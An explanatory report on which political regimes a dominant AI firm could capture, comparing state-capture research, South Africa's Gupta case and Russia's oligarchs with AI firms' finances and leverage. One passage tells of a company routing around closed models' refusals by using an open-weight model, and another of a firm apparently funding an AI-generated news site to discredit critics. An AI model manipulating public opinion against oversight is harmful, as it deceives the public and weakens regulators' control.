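# Which political regimes are most vulnerable to capture by a dominant AI firm

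## What does it mean for a firm to rule through a captured state?

State capture occurs when private actors shape laws, decrees or court rulings for their own benefit. The term took on its present meaning around 2000, when researchers at the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development applied it to the new business magnates of the former Soviet bloc. Scholars have since applied it to other countries, including Hungary and South Africa. The concept is relevant to artificial intelligence because a government may come to depend on a dominant AI firm, one whose systems it needs and cannot soon replace with a rival's. Such a firm is still hypothetical, and no AI company has captured a state in the full sense. Judgments about which political regimes it could most easily control therefore have to be based on what other firms have done to other governments.

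In a captured state, parliament still votes, ministers still sign decrees and judges still hear cases, but someone outside the government settles much of what they decide. It is harder to say how much that outsider must settle before we can call it rule, and corruption in the everyday sense is a poor guide.

### Writing the rules and bending them

*Seize the state, seize the day*, a 2000 World Bank paper by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, distinguishes three ways firms seek favours from the state. In administrative corruption, a firm pays officials to apply existing rules in its favour. In state capture, it shapes the rules themselves by paying officials or politicians. In influence, it shapes the rules without paying anyone.

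A captor firm buys the law itself. A bribe that leaves the law as it was is administrative corruption, whatever its size and whoever takes it. In *State Capture in Transition*, a later submission to South Africa's commission of inquiry into state capture, Hellman and Kaufmann apply that label to both a motorist's small payment to a policeman and a large firm's bribe to a politician for an exemption from regulations. Kaufmann (2024), in *State Capture Matters*, describes ordinary firms as "takers" of the business environment and captors as its "shapers", and he thinks shaping may do more damage by orders of magnitude. This estimate rests on reasoning rather than measurement, because the losses are very hard to add up.

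Later definitions of capture no longer required illicit payments. Hellman and Kaufmann told the commission that capture can be legal, because people who control the rules also control what the rules forbid, and they named lobbying and campaign finance among the channels. Kaufmann adds that legal capture is to be expected in richer countries, where working prosecutors and courts give a firm that wants favours good reason to change the law first and then stay within it. The wider definition suits AI companies better, since they have little need to pay bribes. But dropping the requirement of illicit payment removes the easiest way to tell capture from ordinary lobbying.

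*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of industry influence in the United States, offers another definition of capture, in which a policy must go against the public interest and result from industry influence. This excludes bad policies that no firm sought and good policies that firms lobbied for. Some lobbying is useful, since regulators of a new technology need to learn from the people who build it. The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about the public interest, and Wei and colleagues themselves call the goals of AI regulation contested. Asking whether the government could have refused is an easier way to find out who rules.

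Their two conditions define regulatory capture, the control of one agency or one field of regulation. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. In the classic case, established companies welcome strict licensing because it keeps newcomers out, though later writers also count companies that lobby for weak rules or none. An AI company that in effect wrote its own safety regulations would have captured a regulator, but it would have gained no say over taxation, the judges or the police. State capture extends that far, to the laws and policies that shape the state.

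### Capture of the state and capture by the state

Early researchers looked for captors outside the government. Kaufmann now distinguishes capture of the state, by private actors, from capture by the state, in which a leader or another part of the state bends the rules for private gain. Tunisia under President Ben Ali is an example of the second, with the president himself as the captor. After the revolution, the authorities confiscated 220 firms that belonged to his family, and a study by Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora, which Kaufmann reviews, found evidence that capture had benefited the family's businesses.

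The two kinds can look the same from outside. Contracts and licences go to a few favoured firms, the law protects those firms from competitors, and investigators leave them alone. Current usage also blurs the distinction. According to Ismail (2025), people now generally understand state capture as close collusion between the executive and a narrow elite, usually wealthy businesspeople, which doesn't specify which side leads. The Conversation's *State capture in South Africa* treats the phrase as the local name for kleptocracy, or government by thieves. Kaufmann's worldwide index of state capture scores both kinds on the same variables.

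A quarrel between the firm and the government would show which of them is in control. If the firm can get a minister dismissed, it has captured at least that part of the state. If the ruler can take the firm away from its owners, he has more power than they do, however rich they are. But partners who profit from each other have good reason to avoid a public quarrel, so good evidence tends to come late, from court cases or after someone has lost power.

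### The Guptas in South Africa

South Africa produced an unusual amount of such evidence. The Gupta family, who settled there in 1993, were friends of Jacob Zuma, president from 2009 to 2018. A judicial commission led by Raymond Zondo later concluded that the family had used Zuma to get control of public institutions. Zuma and the Guptas deny any wrongdoing, MyJoyOnline reported.

According to the commission's findings, the family mainly had power over who held which office. In October 2015 the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, went to the Guptas' house in Johannesburg. He testified that one of the brothers offered him R600 million to become finance minister and work with them, and said of the president that "the old man will do anything we tell him to do" (quoted in Daily Maverick, 2022). The brother also claimed to control the prosecuting authority and the intelligence agency. According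 to the Public Protector's 2016 report, as summarised in *Guptas considered Treasury a 'stumbling block'* (Engineering News), Jonas was to remove the director general of the National Treasury and other senior staff if he took the job.

Jonas refused. Within weeks, Zuma still dismissed the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, and appointed Des van Rooyen. In *Zuma was at the Guptas' beck and call*, the journalist Davis (2022) recounts that the new minister arrived with two advisers he plainly did not know; he got one of their names wrong in his submission to the commission. Zondo concluded that the Guptas had picked the advisers.

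Much of this rests on Jonas's word, and the accounts differ on the important question of who made the offer. The 2016 report named Ajay Gupta, but the commission concluded from cellphone records and other documents that it was his brother Rajesh. Zondo believed Jonas partly because the story matched other conduct. He had found that the family offered a bribe to an acting head of South African Airways, and the Mail & Guardian noted that an earlier part of his report dealt with the removal of Themba Maseko, the government's communications chief.

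The family succeeded at some state institutions but not at others. At Eskom, the state electricity company, the commission found that Zuma, his ally Dudu Myeni and the minister Lynne Brown had worked together to hand over control. The commission estimates that state capture tainted about R57 billion of public spending, more than 97% of it at Eskom and the freight company Transnet, and that at least R15 billion reached the Gupta enterprise, according to the South African government's *State Capture Commission of Inquiry frequently asked questions*. But under Nene and his successor Pravin Gordhan, the Treasury refused a nuclear deal, a venture of the state arms maker Denel and several airline transactions, as Polity reported in *Rajesh Gupta must be charged for offering bribe that Mcebisi Jonas refused* (2022). The headings of the Zondo Commission's *Part IV* refer to "the capture of Eskom"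 but only to "the attempted capture of the National Treasury".

Several people outside the president's control obstructed him. Investors reacted so badly to Van Rooyen's appointment that Zuma had to bring Gordhan back. In 2017 Zuma dismissed Gordhan and Jonas, citing an intelligence report that Zondo thought Zuma probably knew to be worthless. But leaders of his own party, the African National Congress, stopped him from installing Brian Molefe, who was already implicated in wrongdoing at state companies. According to Corruption Watch's *Zondo commission final report* (2022), Zondo gave most of the credit to Nene and Gordhan but also praised Treasury staff, the media and civil society.

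The exposure began with the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, an ombudsman. In October 2016 she recommended a commission of inquiry headed by a judge whom the Chief Justice, rather than Zuma, would choose. The North Gauteng High Court held that her remedy was binding, and in January 2018 Zuma appointed the commission, which later condemned him. It held more than 400 days of televised hearings and delivered its report in parts between January and June 2022. It could search premises and compel testimony but could not convict anyone, and its findings do not bind the government. In April 2022 the Guptas were still evading extradition.

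### When influence becomes rule

The Guptas got a great deal from the South African state, but did they rule it? Informal rule, as distinct from capture of this or that institution, means that the formal government stays in place while a firm settles its important decisions across several fields of policy. Four questions test for it:

1. Does the firm get its way when the government would have chosen otherwise?
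2. Does it do so in several fields of policy, including some outside its own business?
3. Does it do so repeatedly?
4. Does it still do so after a change of leader?

The opening question guards against the common mistake of treating agreement with an industry as obedience to it. Ministers may deregulate, for example, because they believe in deregulation. To tell the two apart, we need some evidence of what the responsible officials wanted. In South Africa, the finance ministers' refusals provide it. On that evidence, the Guptas got their way at Eskom but mostly failed at the Treasury. They meet the test of repetition but only partly meet the test of breadth. Their influence extended over electricity, freight and government communications, but they used it mainly to get people appointed and win contracts. The commission accordingly defined state capture in South Africa as a project to redirect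 public resources, whereas Hellman and his co-authors had in mind firms that buy laws.

The Guptas fail on the fourth question because their power depended on one man, Jacob Zuma, and did not last after he left office. Their capture of the state was deep, but it fell short of informal rule.

The test has two weaknesses. If a dictator stays in power for thirty years, there is no change of leader to observe, so the answer to the last question is "unknown". The second weakness is a bigger problem for AI: the test may miss a firm that shapes what officials want, because such a firm will seldom have to overrule them. Of the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed, 15 named agenda-setting (steering which problems and remedies policymakers consider) as a means of industry influence on American AI policy, and nine mentioned the companies' control over information.

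### Four kinds of regime

Who a firm would have to win over depends on the regime. In a lobbying-heavy democracy such as the United States, elections are competitive, and private money legally plays a large part in campaigns and lawmaking. In a personalist autocracy such as Russia under Vladimir Putin, one person controls appointments and policy, and no party or army can overrule him. In a single-party state such as China, a disciplined ruling party controls appointments and policy and can outlast any one leader. A weak state such as Somalia cannot reliably tax, police or administer its own territory.

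Real countries mix these features. A weak state may also be a democracy or a dictatorship, because weakness describes what a state can do, while the other labels describe who controls it. Russia has a ruling party, and power in China has become more personal under Xi Jinping. South Africa under Zuma fits none of the labels well. It had competitive elections and independent courts, but also a long-dominant party and a president who could hand out posts at state companies.

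Countries also move from one type to another, and capture may be one of the causes. Kaufmann suggests, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that heavily captured democracies are more likely to slide towards autocracy. This could work against the captor, since an autocrat is better placed than an elected president to turn on his patrons.

### Absorption, and the ground in between

The opposite of informal rule is absorption, in which the state gains control of the firm's main decisions through ownership, party control, legal orders or the firm's dependence on contracts. To test for it, one can reverse the first question and ask whether the government gets its way when the firm would have chosen otherwise. Ownership alone is weak evidence of absorption. Eskom belonged to the South African state, yet Zondo found that the government "had relinquished the control to the Guptas". Hellman and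 Kaufmann also warn that powerful state-owned firms can use their closeness to politicians to shape laws in their own interest. If a ministry nationalised an AI company but had no one who understood its systems, it might still take instruction from the company's engineers.

Mutual dependence lies between the two outcomes. The firm needs the rulers for its rents, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay, often from a licence, a monopoly or a subsidy. The rulers need the firm's money or, in the case of AI, its systems, and neither side can easily replace the other. The collusion that Ismail describes is often of this kind, and there are traces of it even in the Gupta case. DW reported that the commission also examined the State Security Agency, which allegedly went after Zuma's political enemies, so the president may have been pursuing his own ends while serving the family's.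 Under mutual dependence, each side wins some disputes and gives way in others, and much depends on which could last longer without the other.

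## What could an AI firm give a government or withhold from it?

Whether an AI firm or a government could last longer without the other depends on what each can take away. The firm can offer investment, protection against hackers, working systems, persuasion and expertise, and it can threaten to withdraw most of them. The government can threaten the firm's buildings, electricity, chips and right to sell abroad. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) describes these favours and threats and stresses that firms and states both compete and collaborate. Its cases come from the great powers, so they are a weaker guide to a country like Liberia, whose government controls few of the things an AI firm needs.

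### What the firm brings to a bargain

Investment is the most visible thing an AI firm can offer or withhold. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, published accounts in October and November 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Data centres on that scale bring construction work and local taxes. Taxes on profit matter less at present because the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Singh and Reuel argue that a country whose economy leans on technology companies may hesitate to regulate them, because the companies can threaten to leave. They cite Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7% of GDP in 2024. But that figure covers a whole industry of competing firms, and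 no single firm could remove that much of the economy by leaving.

Cyber capability is a newer asset. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners were already using it to find and fix them. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. The timing suggests that AI found many of them but doesn't prove it. A firm with such a model can decide who repairs their systems first, which would matter a great deal to a defence ministry or a central bank.

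An AI firm can also refuse to help. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it turned to closed models, whose makers keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to themselves. The models' built-in safeguards blocked the request. @IT's Japanese article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Hugging Face then defended itself with a substitute, GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anybody can download. Safeguards could block a government's requests in the same way during an emergency, even if nobody at the firm had decided to withhold help.

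Officials may also come to depend on a firm's systems for everyday work. The evidence so far is mostly commercial. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, and more than half of the Fortune 500 were each paying it at least $100,000 a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. These figures show demand, but not whether customers would be unable to leave. Anthropic warned investors that customers could cut their spending, switch to cheaper models or adopt open-source ones, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, forecasts that dependence will spread through the economy, the military and daily life, and classes it as difficult to reverse. A ministry would find it very hard to stop using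 a firm's systems if it had let go the staff who used to do the work and kept its records in a form that no other supplier could read.

Persuasion is harder to value. Barnett warns that AI companies may use their own systems to turn the public against regulation, and he points to one documented case in which a company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. He also cites Costello and colleagues, who concluded in a 2026 paper that language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies. That finding doesn't show that a company could swing an election, where the other side is also campaigning and can buy similar systems.

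The last asset is a firm's knowledge of its own models. Officials who have to ask a company what its system can do will struggle to judge whether the answer is complete. OpenAI declined to disclose the size, hardware or training method of GPT-4, which Singh and Reuel think makes outside oversight harder. Barnett adds that, without disclosure rules, a company could train and release a dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, reports that worries about cybersecurity led the Trump administration to arrange government scrutiny of the most capable models before release, but the scheme was voluntary.

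### What a government can use against the firm

Data centres cannot move. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large ones, and according to Barnett, most AI chips are in the United States. Data centres also need a lot of electricity. Singh and Reuel cite an International Energy Agency forecast that they will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year worldwide by 2030, more than double the current amount. A government that controls the grid can cut off a firm's power or threaten to, and one that issues building permits can withhold them.

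Seizing the hardware would not necessarily stop the firm. Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A firm that lost its data centres in one country could therefore keep its model running in another, though it would serve fewer customers. The government might end up with the chips but nobody able to use them to train the next model.

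Chips are a more serious weakness, because a small number of factories make virtually all the advanced ones, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers. The United States is one of the few governments that can exploit this, and it restricts exports of advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration also adopted controls on the weights of certain closed models. Chesterman notes that the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept the controls on chips. A firm's home government, in the country where it is based, can thus decide which foreign customers the firm may serve, a power that host governments in the other countries where it operates don't have.

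AI companies depend on other companies too. Anthropic's computing contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and three other suppliers total roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Google and SpaceXAI also build competing models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the company's return to an operating loss to $5 billion of short-term computing. A government could put pressure on such a firm through its suppliers.

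An AI firm's staff can leave, and Barnett thinks there are still relatively few researchers who can meaningfully advance the leading models. A government could try to hire them, as Singh and Reuel suggest. Firms may come to depend less on these researchers as AI does more of the work. Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees, said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. But this figure is self-reported, and writing code is only part of research.

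Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, while a separate trust chooses most of the board. So a government, or a ruler's wealthy friends, could not gain control of the firm by buying shares on the stock exchange. They would have to use the law, contracts or pressure on a small group of people.

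### How far any firm is from dominance

No AI firm is irreplaceable yet. OpenAI came closest with GPT-4, which topped Epoch AI's capabilities index, a single score combining many tests, for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published in mid-2026. Epoch counts models rather than companies, so the 17 changes include cases where a firm's new model overtook its older one.

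Open-weight models are close behind the best closed models. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate based on a different index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags depend on the day they are measured, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in November. The estimates also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

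The gap is wider on cyber tasks, where open-weight models trail by six to seven months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. A foreign government that insists on the best model can therefore choose among several companies, but so far all of them are American and answer to the US government.

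How much a lag matters depends on the job. The research firm RedMonk, whose analysis @IT summarises, argues that customers need a model that is good enough, and that open-weight models reached that point between April and July 2026. A tax office could probably work with a six-month-old model, but a cyber defence agency may need the newest one because its opponents may have it. If a firm does become irreplaceable, it will probably happen first in security work.

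Customers have already started to switch. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT, which cites RedMonk, which in turn cites another institute. OpenRouter's users are unusually ready to change supplier, so the figure overstates the shift in the wider market. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models, now processes twice as much text a day as OpenAI's service for developers did at the end of March. The dates differ, and volume is a poor guide to revenue, but people are evidently using these models for real work.

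Governments could still lose access to the open models that serve as substitutes. Kimi K3, an earlier version of the leading open model, is too large for most users to run on their own machines, so a state without data centres would need someone to host it. Political restrictions could also limit access. In late July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 came out, the White House hinted at banning American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of the week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. A ban would give sellers of closed models extra profit from reduced competition, and it could bring about the dominance that competition has so far prevented.

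### The firm's revenue beside the governments'

Anthropic took in about $35.3 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, made up of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and about $2.04 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The figure for that quarter is the $4.585 billion for all of 2025 in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* minus the $2.545 billion for January to September 2025 in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026).

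The government of Liberia raises about $1 billion a year, Guatemala's $15 billion, South Korea's $450 billion and the US federal government $5 trillion. These are rough orders of magnitude for the mid-2020s, and countries define revenue differently. By these figures, Anthropic takes in about 35 times as much as Liberia's government and more than twice as much as Guatemala's, but about 8% as much as South Korea's and less than 1% as much as the US federal government. At its third-quarter pace it would take in $68 billion a year, still little more than 1% of US federal revenue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth had begun to slow.

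This comparison overstates the firm's power. The firm spends most of its revenue, and its purchase and lease commitments are about 25 times what it earned in the year. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. All its customers pay by choice, whereas a government collects taxes by law and can arrest people who refuse to pay. Even Liberia can cancel a licence or detain a manager. Trading income alone would not have given the British East India Company its power to govern territory. By the 19th century it also had a private army and collected taxes, as Singh and Reuel recall.

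Revenue also understates what a firm could do, because influence over officials costs far less than the budgets they control. Mcebisi Jonas said he refused a bribe from the Guptas of some tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Most governments have already promised their money to employees, pensioners and creditors, so a firm with far less income than a government may have more to spend freely.

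### Which assets matter in which regime

Politicians in a lobbying-heavy democracy have to win elections, so a firm's most useful assets there are campaign money, jobs in the right districts and perhaps persuasion. Technical expertise helps it get politicians' attention between elections. A firm doesn't need the best model for any of this, and one that had fallen behind its rivals could still finance a campaign. A firm could therefore gain political influence in a democracy well before it became technically dominant.

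Where elections don't decide who rules, surveillance and policing matter more. Singh and Reuel list political monitoring and propaganda among the services that AI firms can provide to states, but add that the same technology could help people get around censorship. A personalist ruler therefore has reason to both want and fear the technology, particularly since a company that watches his rivals could also collect information about him. A single-party state has a large organisation of its own and can support several suppliers. China backs Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion, according to @IT.

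In a weak state, the most useful thing the firm can offer may be basic administration, such as a working payroll, a land register and a list of taxpayers. An older and cheaper model might be enough for this, but the government would have few trained people to take over if the supplier left. It would also have little leverage to make the supplier stay. Liberia's government, for example, collects about as much revenue in a year as Anthropic does in ten days.

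## When did firms capture the state after communism, and when did they lose it?

The best-documented cases of private firms gaining power over governments come from the former Soviet bloc in the 1990s. Few sizable private firms existed there before 1989, but within ten years some firms were buying laws and decrees. In Russia, the richest business owners helped Boris Yeltsin win re-election in 1996, then lost most of their political power under his successor, Vladimir Putin.

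### Why early winners stop reform halfway

Most economists who wrote about market reform expected resistance from the people it made poorer. They expected closing factories and freeing prices to cause hardship at first, with output falling and then growing in a J-shaped curve, and voters might throw the reformers out before the recovery came. They usually advised shielding governments from public pressure until enough people had benefited. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, argued that this advice targeted the wrong people, because the most serious opposition came from those who had already grown rich from the early stages of reform.

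Some governments let companies trade abroad before freeing prices at home. The manager of a state enterprise could, for example, buy oil at the subsidised domestic price and sell it to foreigners at the world price. If the domestic price were $5 a barrel and the world price $18, a manager who exported a million barrels a year would make $13 million, before costs, without producing anything new.

Freeing the domestic price would end this business. It would also make the economy more efficient, and the manager would get some share of the benefit. He would still oppose it as long as

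*s* × *G* < *R*

where *G* is the gain to the whole economy, *s* is his share of it and *R* is the rent he would lose. If the reform added $500 million to national income and his share was 1%, he would gain $5 million and lose $13 million. But he would not want central planning back either, because the planners would stop him exporting. A half-finished market suits him better than a finished one or none at all.

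Hellman calls this outcome a partial reform equilibrium. The winners could often bring it about because governments carried out reform through a long series of separate decisions about prices, banks and monopolies, many of them made between elections. A few exporters with millions at stake will fight over each decision, while the many people who each lose a little seldom organise. Hellman found that other winners resisted reform too. Bankers who profited from distorted financial markets opposed efforts to bring down inflation, and local officials kept new firms out of their regions to protect their share of local monopolies.

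If Hellman is right, countries that stopped halfway through reform should have done worse than those that went further, and their gains should have gone to fewer people. He sorted the countries not affected by war into four groups, using a World Bank index of how far they had freed prices, trade and entry into business.

| Extent of reform | Output in 1994 as a share of 1989 | Rise in income inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
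|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83% | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57% | 53% |
| Slow | 72% | 30% |

Countries that had partly reformed lost more output than those that had hardly reformed, and their inequality (measured by the Gini coefficient) rose fastest. In Russia it doubled, and the richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points. Hellman doesn't claim that these figures prove a cause. They also show who gained but not what the winners did to keep their gains, so researchers had to ask firms about that.

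### What managers reported in 1999

In late 1999 the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development interviewed the owners or managers of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. Most national samples had 125 to 150 firms, but Poland's had 250 and Russia's had 550, according to Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*. Interviewers asked whether private payments to officials had directly and significantly affected the firm, with separate questions about parliament, the executive, the criminal and civil courts, the central bank and political parties. They also asked how often the firm itself made unofficial payments to influence new laws, decrees or regulations. The researchers classified a firm as a captor firm if it answered "sometimes" or more often.

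Hellman and Schankerman (2000), in *Intervention, corruption and capture*, turned the answers from 20 of the countries into two scores, leaving out the courts. Pervasiveness is the share of firms that said the sale of laws or presidential decrees had significantly affected them. Concentration is 1 − *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of affected firms and *c* is the number of those that are captors, so a high score means that few of the affected firms pay. If 45 firms out of 150 were affected and nine of those were captors, pervasiveness would be 30% and concentration 0.8.

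More than 30% of firms reported a significant effect in Azerbaijan, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine, compared with fewer than 10% in Armenia, Belarus, Hungary, Slovenia and Uzbekistan. Hellman and Schankerman classed ten of the 20 countries as high-capture: the first four, plus Bulgaria, Croatia, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan, Romania and Slovakia.

Hellman and Kaufmann later told the South African commission that captor firms in high-capture countries grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to have gained more secure property rights. In low-capture countries, captor firms had few advantages. Capture harmed the other firms, and Hellman and colleagues estimated that it reduced growth across the whole enterprise sector by about ten percentage points over three years.

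The firms that captured the state were mostly new. Large old firms with formal ties to the state already had influence and didn't need to pay for it. Hellman and colleagues concluded that new firms paid to make up for weak legal protection and to compete with the old ones. An AI company on which a ministry already depended would be more like one of the old firms, and asking firms about unofficial payments would not reveal its influence.

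The scores have other weaknesses. Managers might not admit to bribery, and those who said others had bought a law may have been repeating rumours. A sample of 550 firms in a country as large as Russia probably included few or none of the companies owned by its most powerful businessmen. Hellman and Schankerman themselves call their measures rough.

Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev (2005), in *Laws for Sale*, avoided some of these problems by looking at legislation. They used the preferential treatment that Russia's regional laws and regulations gave individual firms between 1992 and 2000 to work out which firms had political power and how far each region's rules favoured them. Politically powerful firms performed better on average. In regions with a lot of capture, firms with connections did better still, firms without them did worse, and small businesses grew more slowly.

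Since all the regions were in one country, differences between national governments can't explain this result. Records of favourable laws are better evidence than managers' impressions. But a law that favours a factory doesn't show who wanted it. The owner may have bought it, or the governor may have offered it to protect jobs or reward an ally, in which case the governor was using the firm.

### Does political competition prevent capture?

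Hellman thought the best way to restrain the winners was to give the losers more say. Politicians who face real elections find it harder to enrich a few people at everyone else's expense, and a coalition government includes more groups that can object. When more groups demand a share of the rents, each gets less, and complete reform becomes more attractive.

The figures fit this view. Hellman found a correlation of 0.78 between political rights and the extent of economic reform, and of 0.72 between reform and the breadth of governing coalitions. Countries that had reformed further had also changed leaders more often. Voters did punish reformers, but the new governments kept almost all the reforms. Between 1989 and 1994, only Bulgaria and Slovakia slipped back on the World Bank's index, both slightly. Hellman and Kaufmann report that among countries reforming at the same pace, capture was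 much lower where civil liberties were greater. Hellman and colleagues estimated that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce capture by 15 to 30 percentage points.

These comparisons cover about two dozen countries over a few years, and they do not prove that competition prevents capture. Captors may weaken competition by paying for one side's campaign or buying the newspapers. Something else may also have produced both clean politics and thorough reform. For example, several Central European and Baltic countries hoped to join the European Union, which gave them reason to hold fair elections and finish building their markets. Hellman and Schankerman similarly admit that, in their own results, weak government could be a cause of capture as well as a consequence.

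Belarus and Uzbekistan don't fit the pattern. Both had authoritarian presidents and little reform, yet few firms there complained that laws were being bought, probably because the state still ran much of the economy. Nearly 88% of Belarusian firms said the government intervened in their prices at least sometimes. A low capture score can therefore mean either that the government is independent of business or that businesses are too dependent on the government to capture it.

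Hellman mentions a similar explanation for China, which also reformed only in part. A restrictive state might keep the controlled and free parts of the economy separate enough that nobody can profit from the gap between them. He adds that press reports of corruption in China's state sector suggest limits to this.

### How Russia's oligarchs lost the state

Russia had both competitive elections and a great deal of state capture in the 1990s. An election gave a group of businessmen their best opportunity for it. Russians called them oligarchs because of their wealth and political influence.

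In 1995 the Russian government was short of money, and President Boris Yeltsin seemed likely to lose the next summer's election to the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that banks lend the state money and take shares in some of its most valuable companies as security. In the loans-for-shares auctions late that year, bankers helped to organise sales that they or their associates then won. The government never repaid the loans, and the lenders kept the companies. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, gained control of the oil company Yukos for a few hundred million dollars. Less than a decade later, Yukos was worth tens of billions. The price was low partly because a Communist president might have taken the companies back.

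The bankers could not complete their ownership until after the election, so they needed Yeltsin to win it. Early in 1996 a group of them agreed to finance his campaign. Boris Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky, who had influence over the main television channels, made sure that the coverage favoured him. Yeltsin won in July, and both Potanin and Berezovsky soon had government posts. Nobody can say how many votes the money won him, since he also had the resources of the state behind him and many voters feared a return to communism.

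Even at their strongest, the oligarchs did not always get what they wanted. In 1997 the government sold a large stake in the telephone company Svyazinvest to a group led by Potanin. Gusinsky had expected to get it, and he and Berezovsky used their media to attack the ministers responsible for the sale. The businessmen who had worked together to keep Yeltsin in office were now fighting one another. In August 1998 a financial crash ruined several of their banks.

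Vladimir Putin, who became president in 2000, acted first against the owners of television channels. The authorities arrested Gusinsky that June, and the state gas company, Gazprom, took over his channel the next year. Berezovsky went into exile and gave up his stake in another channel. In July 2000 Putin told leading businessmen at a meeting that "you have yourselves formed this very state", so they should not "blame the mirror" (quoted by Hellman and Kaufmann). Russians generally understood the meeting as an offer to let the businessmen keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Nobody put such a bargain in writing, so only Putin could decide what would break it.

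Khodorkovsky stayed involved in politics. He gave money to opposition parties, and his oil company, Yukos, lobbied parliament against higher oil taxes. He also discussed selling a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company. Armed agents arrested him in October 2003. The tax authorities then claimed more than $20 billion from Yukos for past years, and in December 2004 the state auctioned off its main production unit. The buyer was an unknown company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague found that Russia had expropriated former Yukos shareholders and awarded them about $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay.

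Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when he was arrested, but the state could seize or control most of his assets. The oil fields were in Siberia, the government issued the licences, and a state company owned the main export pipelines. State-owned Rosneft could take over the wells and their workers and keep pumping oil, so the government lost little by destroying his company, Yukos. The other oligarchs had competed with Khodorkovsky for years and could best protect their own businesses by keeping quiet. Ordinary Russians, many of whom regarded the 1995 auctions as theft, had little reason to defend him.

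The 1999 survey suggests a further reason. In high-capture countries, captors bought better protection for their own property while property in general became less secure. Nearly three-quarters of the Russian firms surveyed doubted that the legal system would uphold their contract and property rights in a dispute. Privatisation was supposed to prevent this by creating owners who would demand good courts, but Hellman and Schankerman found only weak evidence that it improved government in low-capture countries, and none in high-capture ones. Owners who can get favours from the president have less reason to demand independent courts, but then have no such courts to protect them when the president changes.

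Putin also needed the oligarchs less than Yeltsin had. Oil prices had risen, the treasury was filling up, he was popular, and his critics no longer owned the main television channels. Businessmen who accepted his terms often stayed rich. Potanin, for instance, kept his share of the metals company Norilsk Nickel. But they lost the ability to act against the president's wishes, and their influence, like that of the Guptas, did not survive a change of leader.

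Hellman expected wider political participation to restrain the winners. In Russia, the president restrained them instead by taking control of television and the courts, which reduced political competition for everyone.

### Estonia's different path

Estonia left the Soviet Union in 1991 with many of the same problems as Russia. By 1999 it had the sixth-lowest pervasiveness score of the 20 countries. Averaged over five kinds of business decision, such as prices and wages, 11.8% of Estonian firms reported government intervention at least sometimes, compared with 21.8% in Russia. About a quarter of Estonian firms doubted that the courts would protect their property, but the figure was similar in Azerbaijan, which had the worst capture of all, so distrust of the courts is a poor guide to capture by itself.

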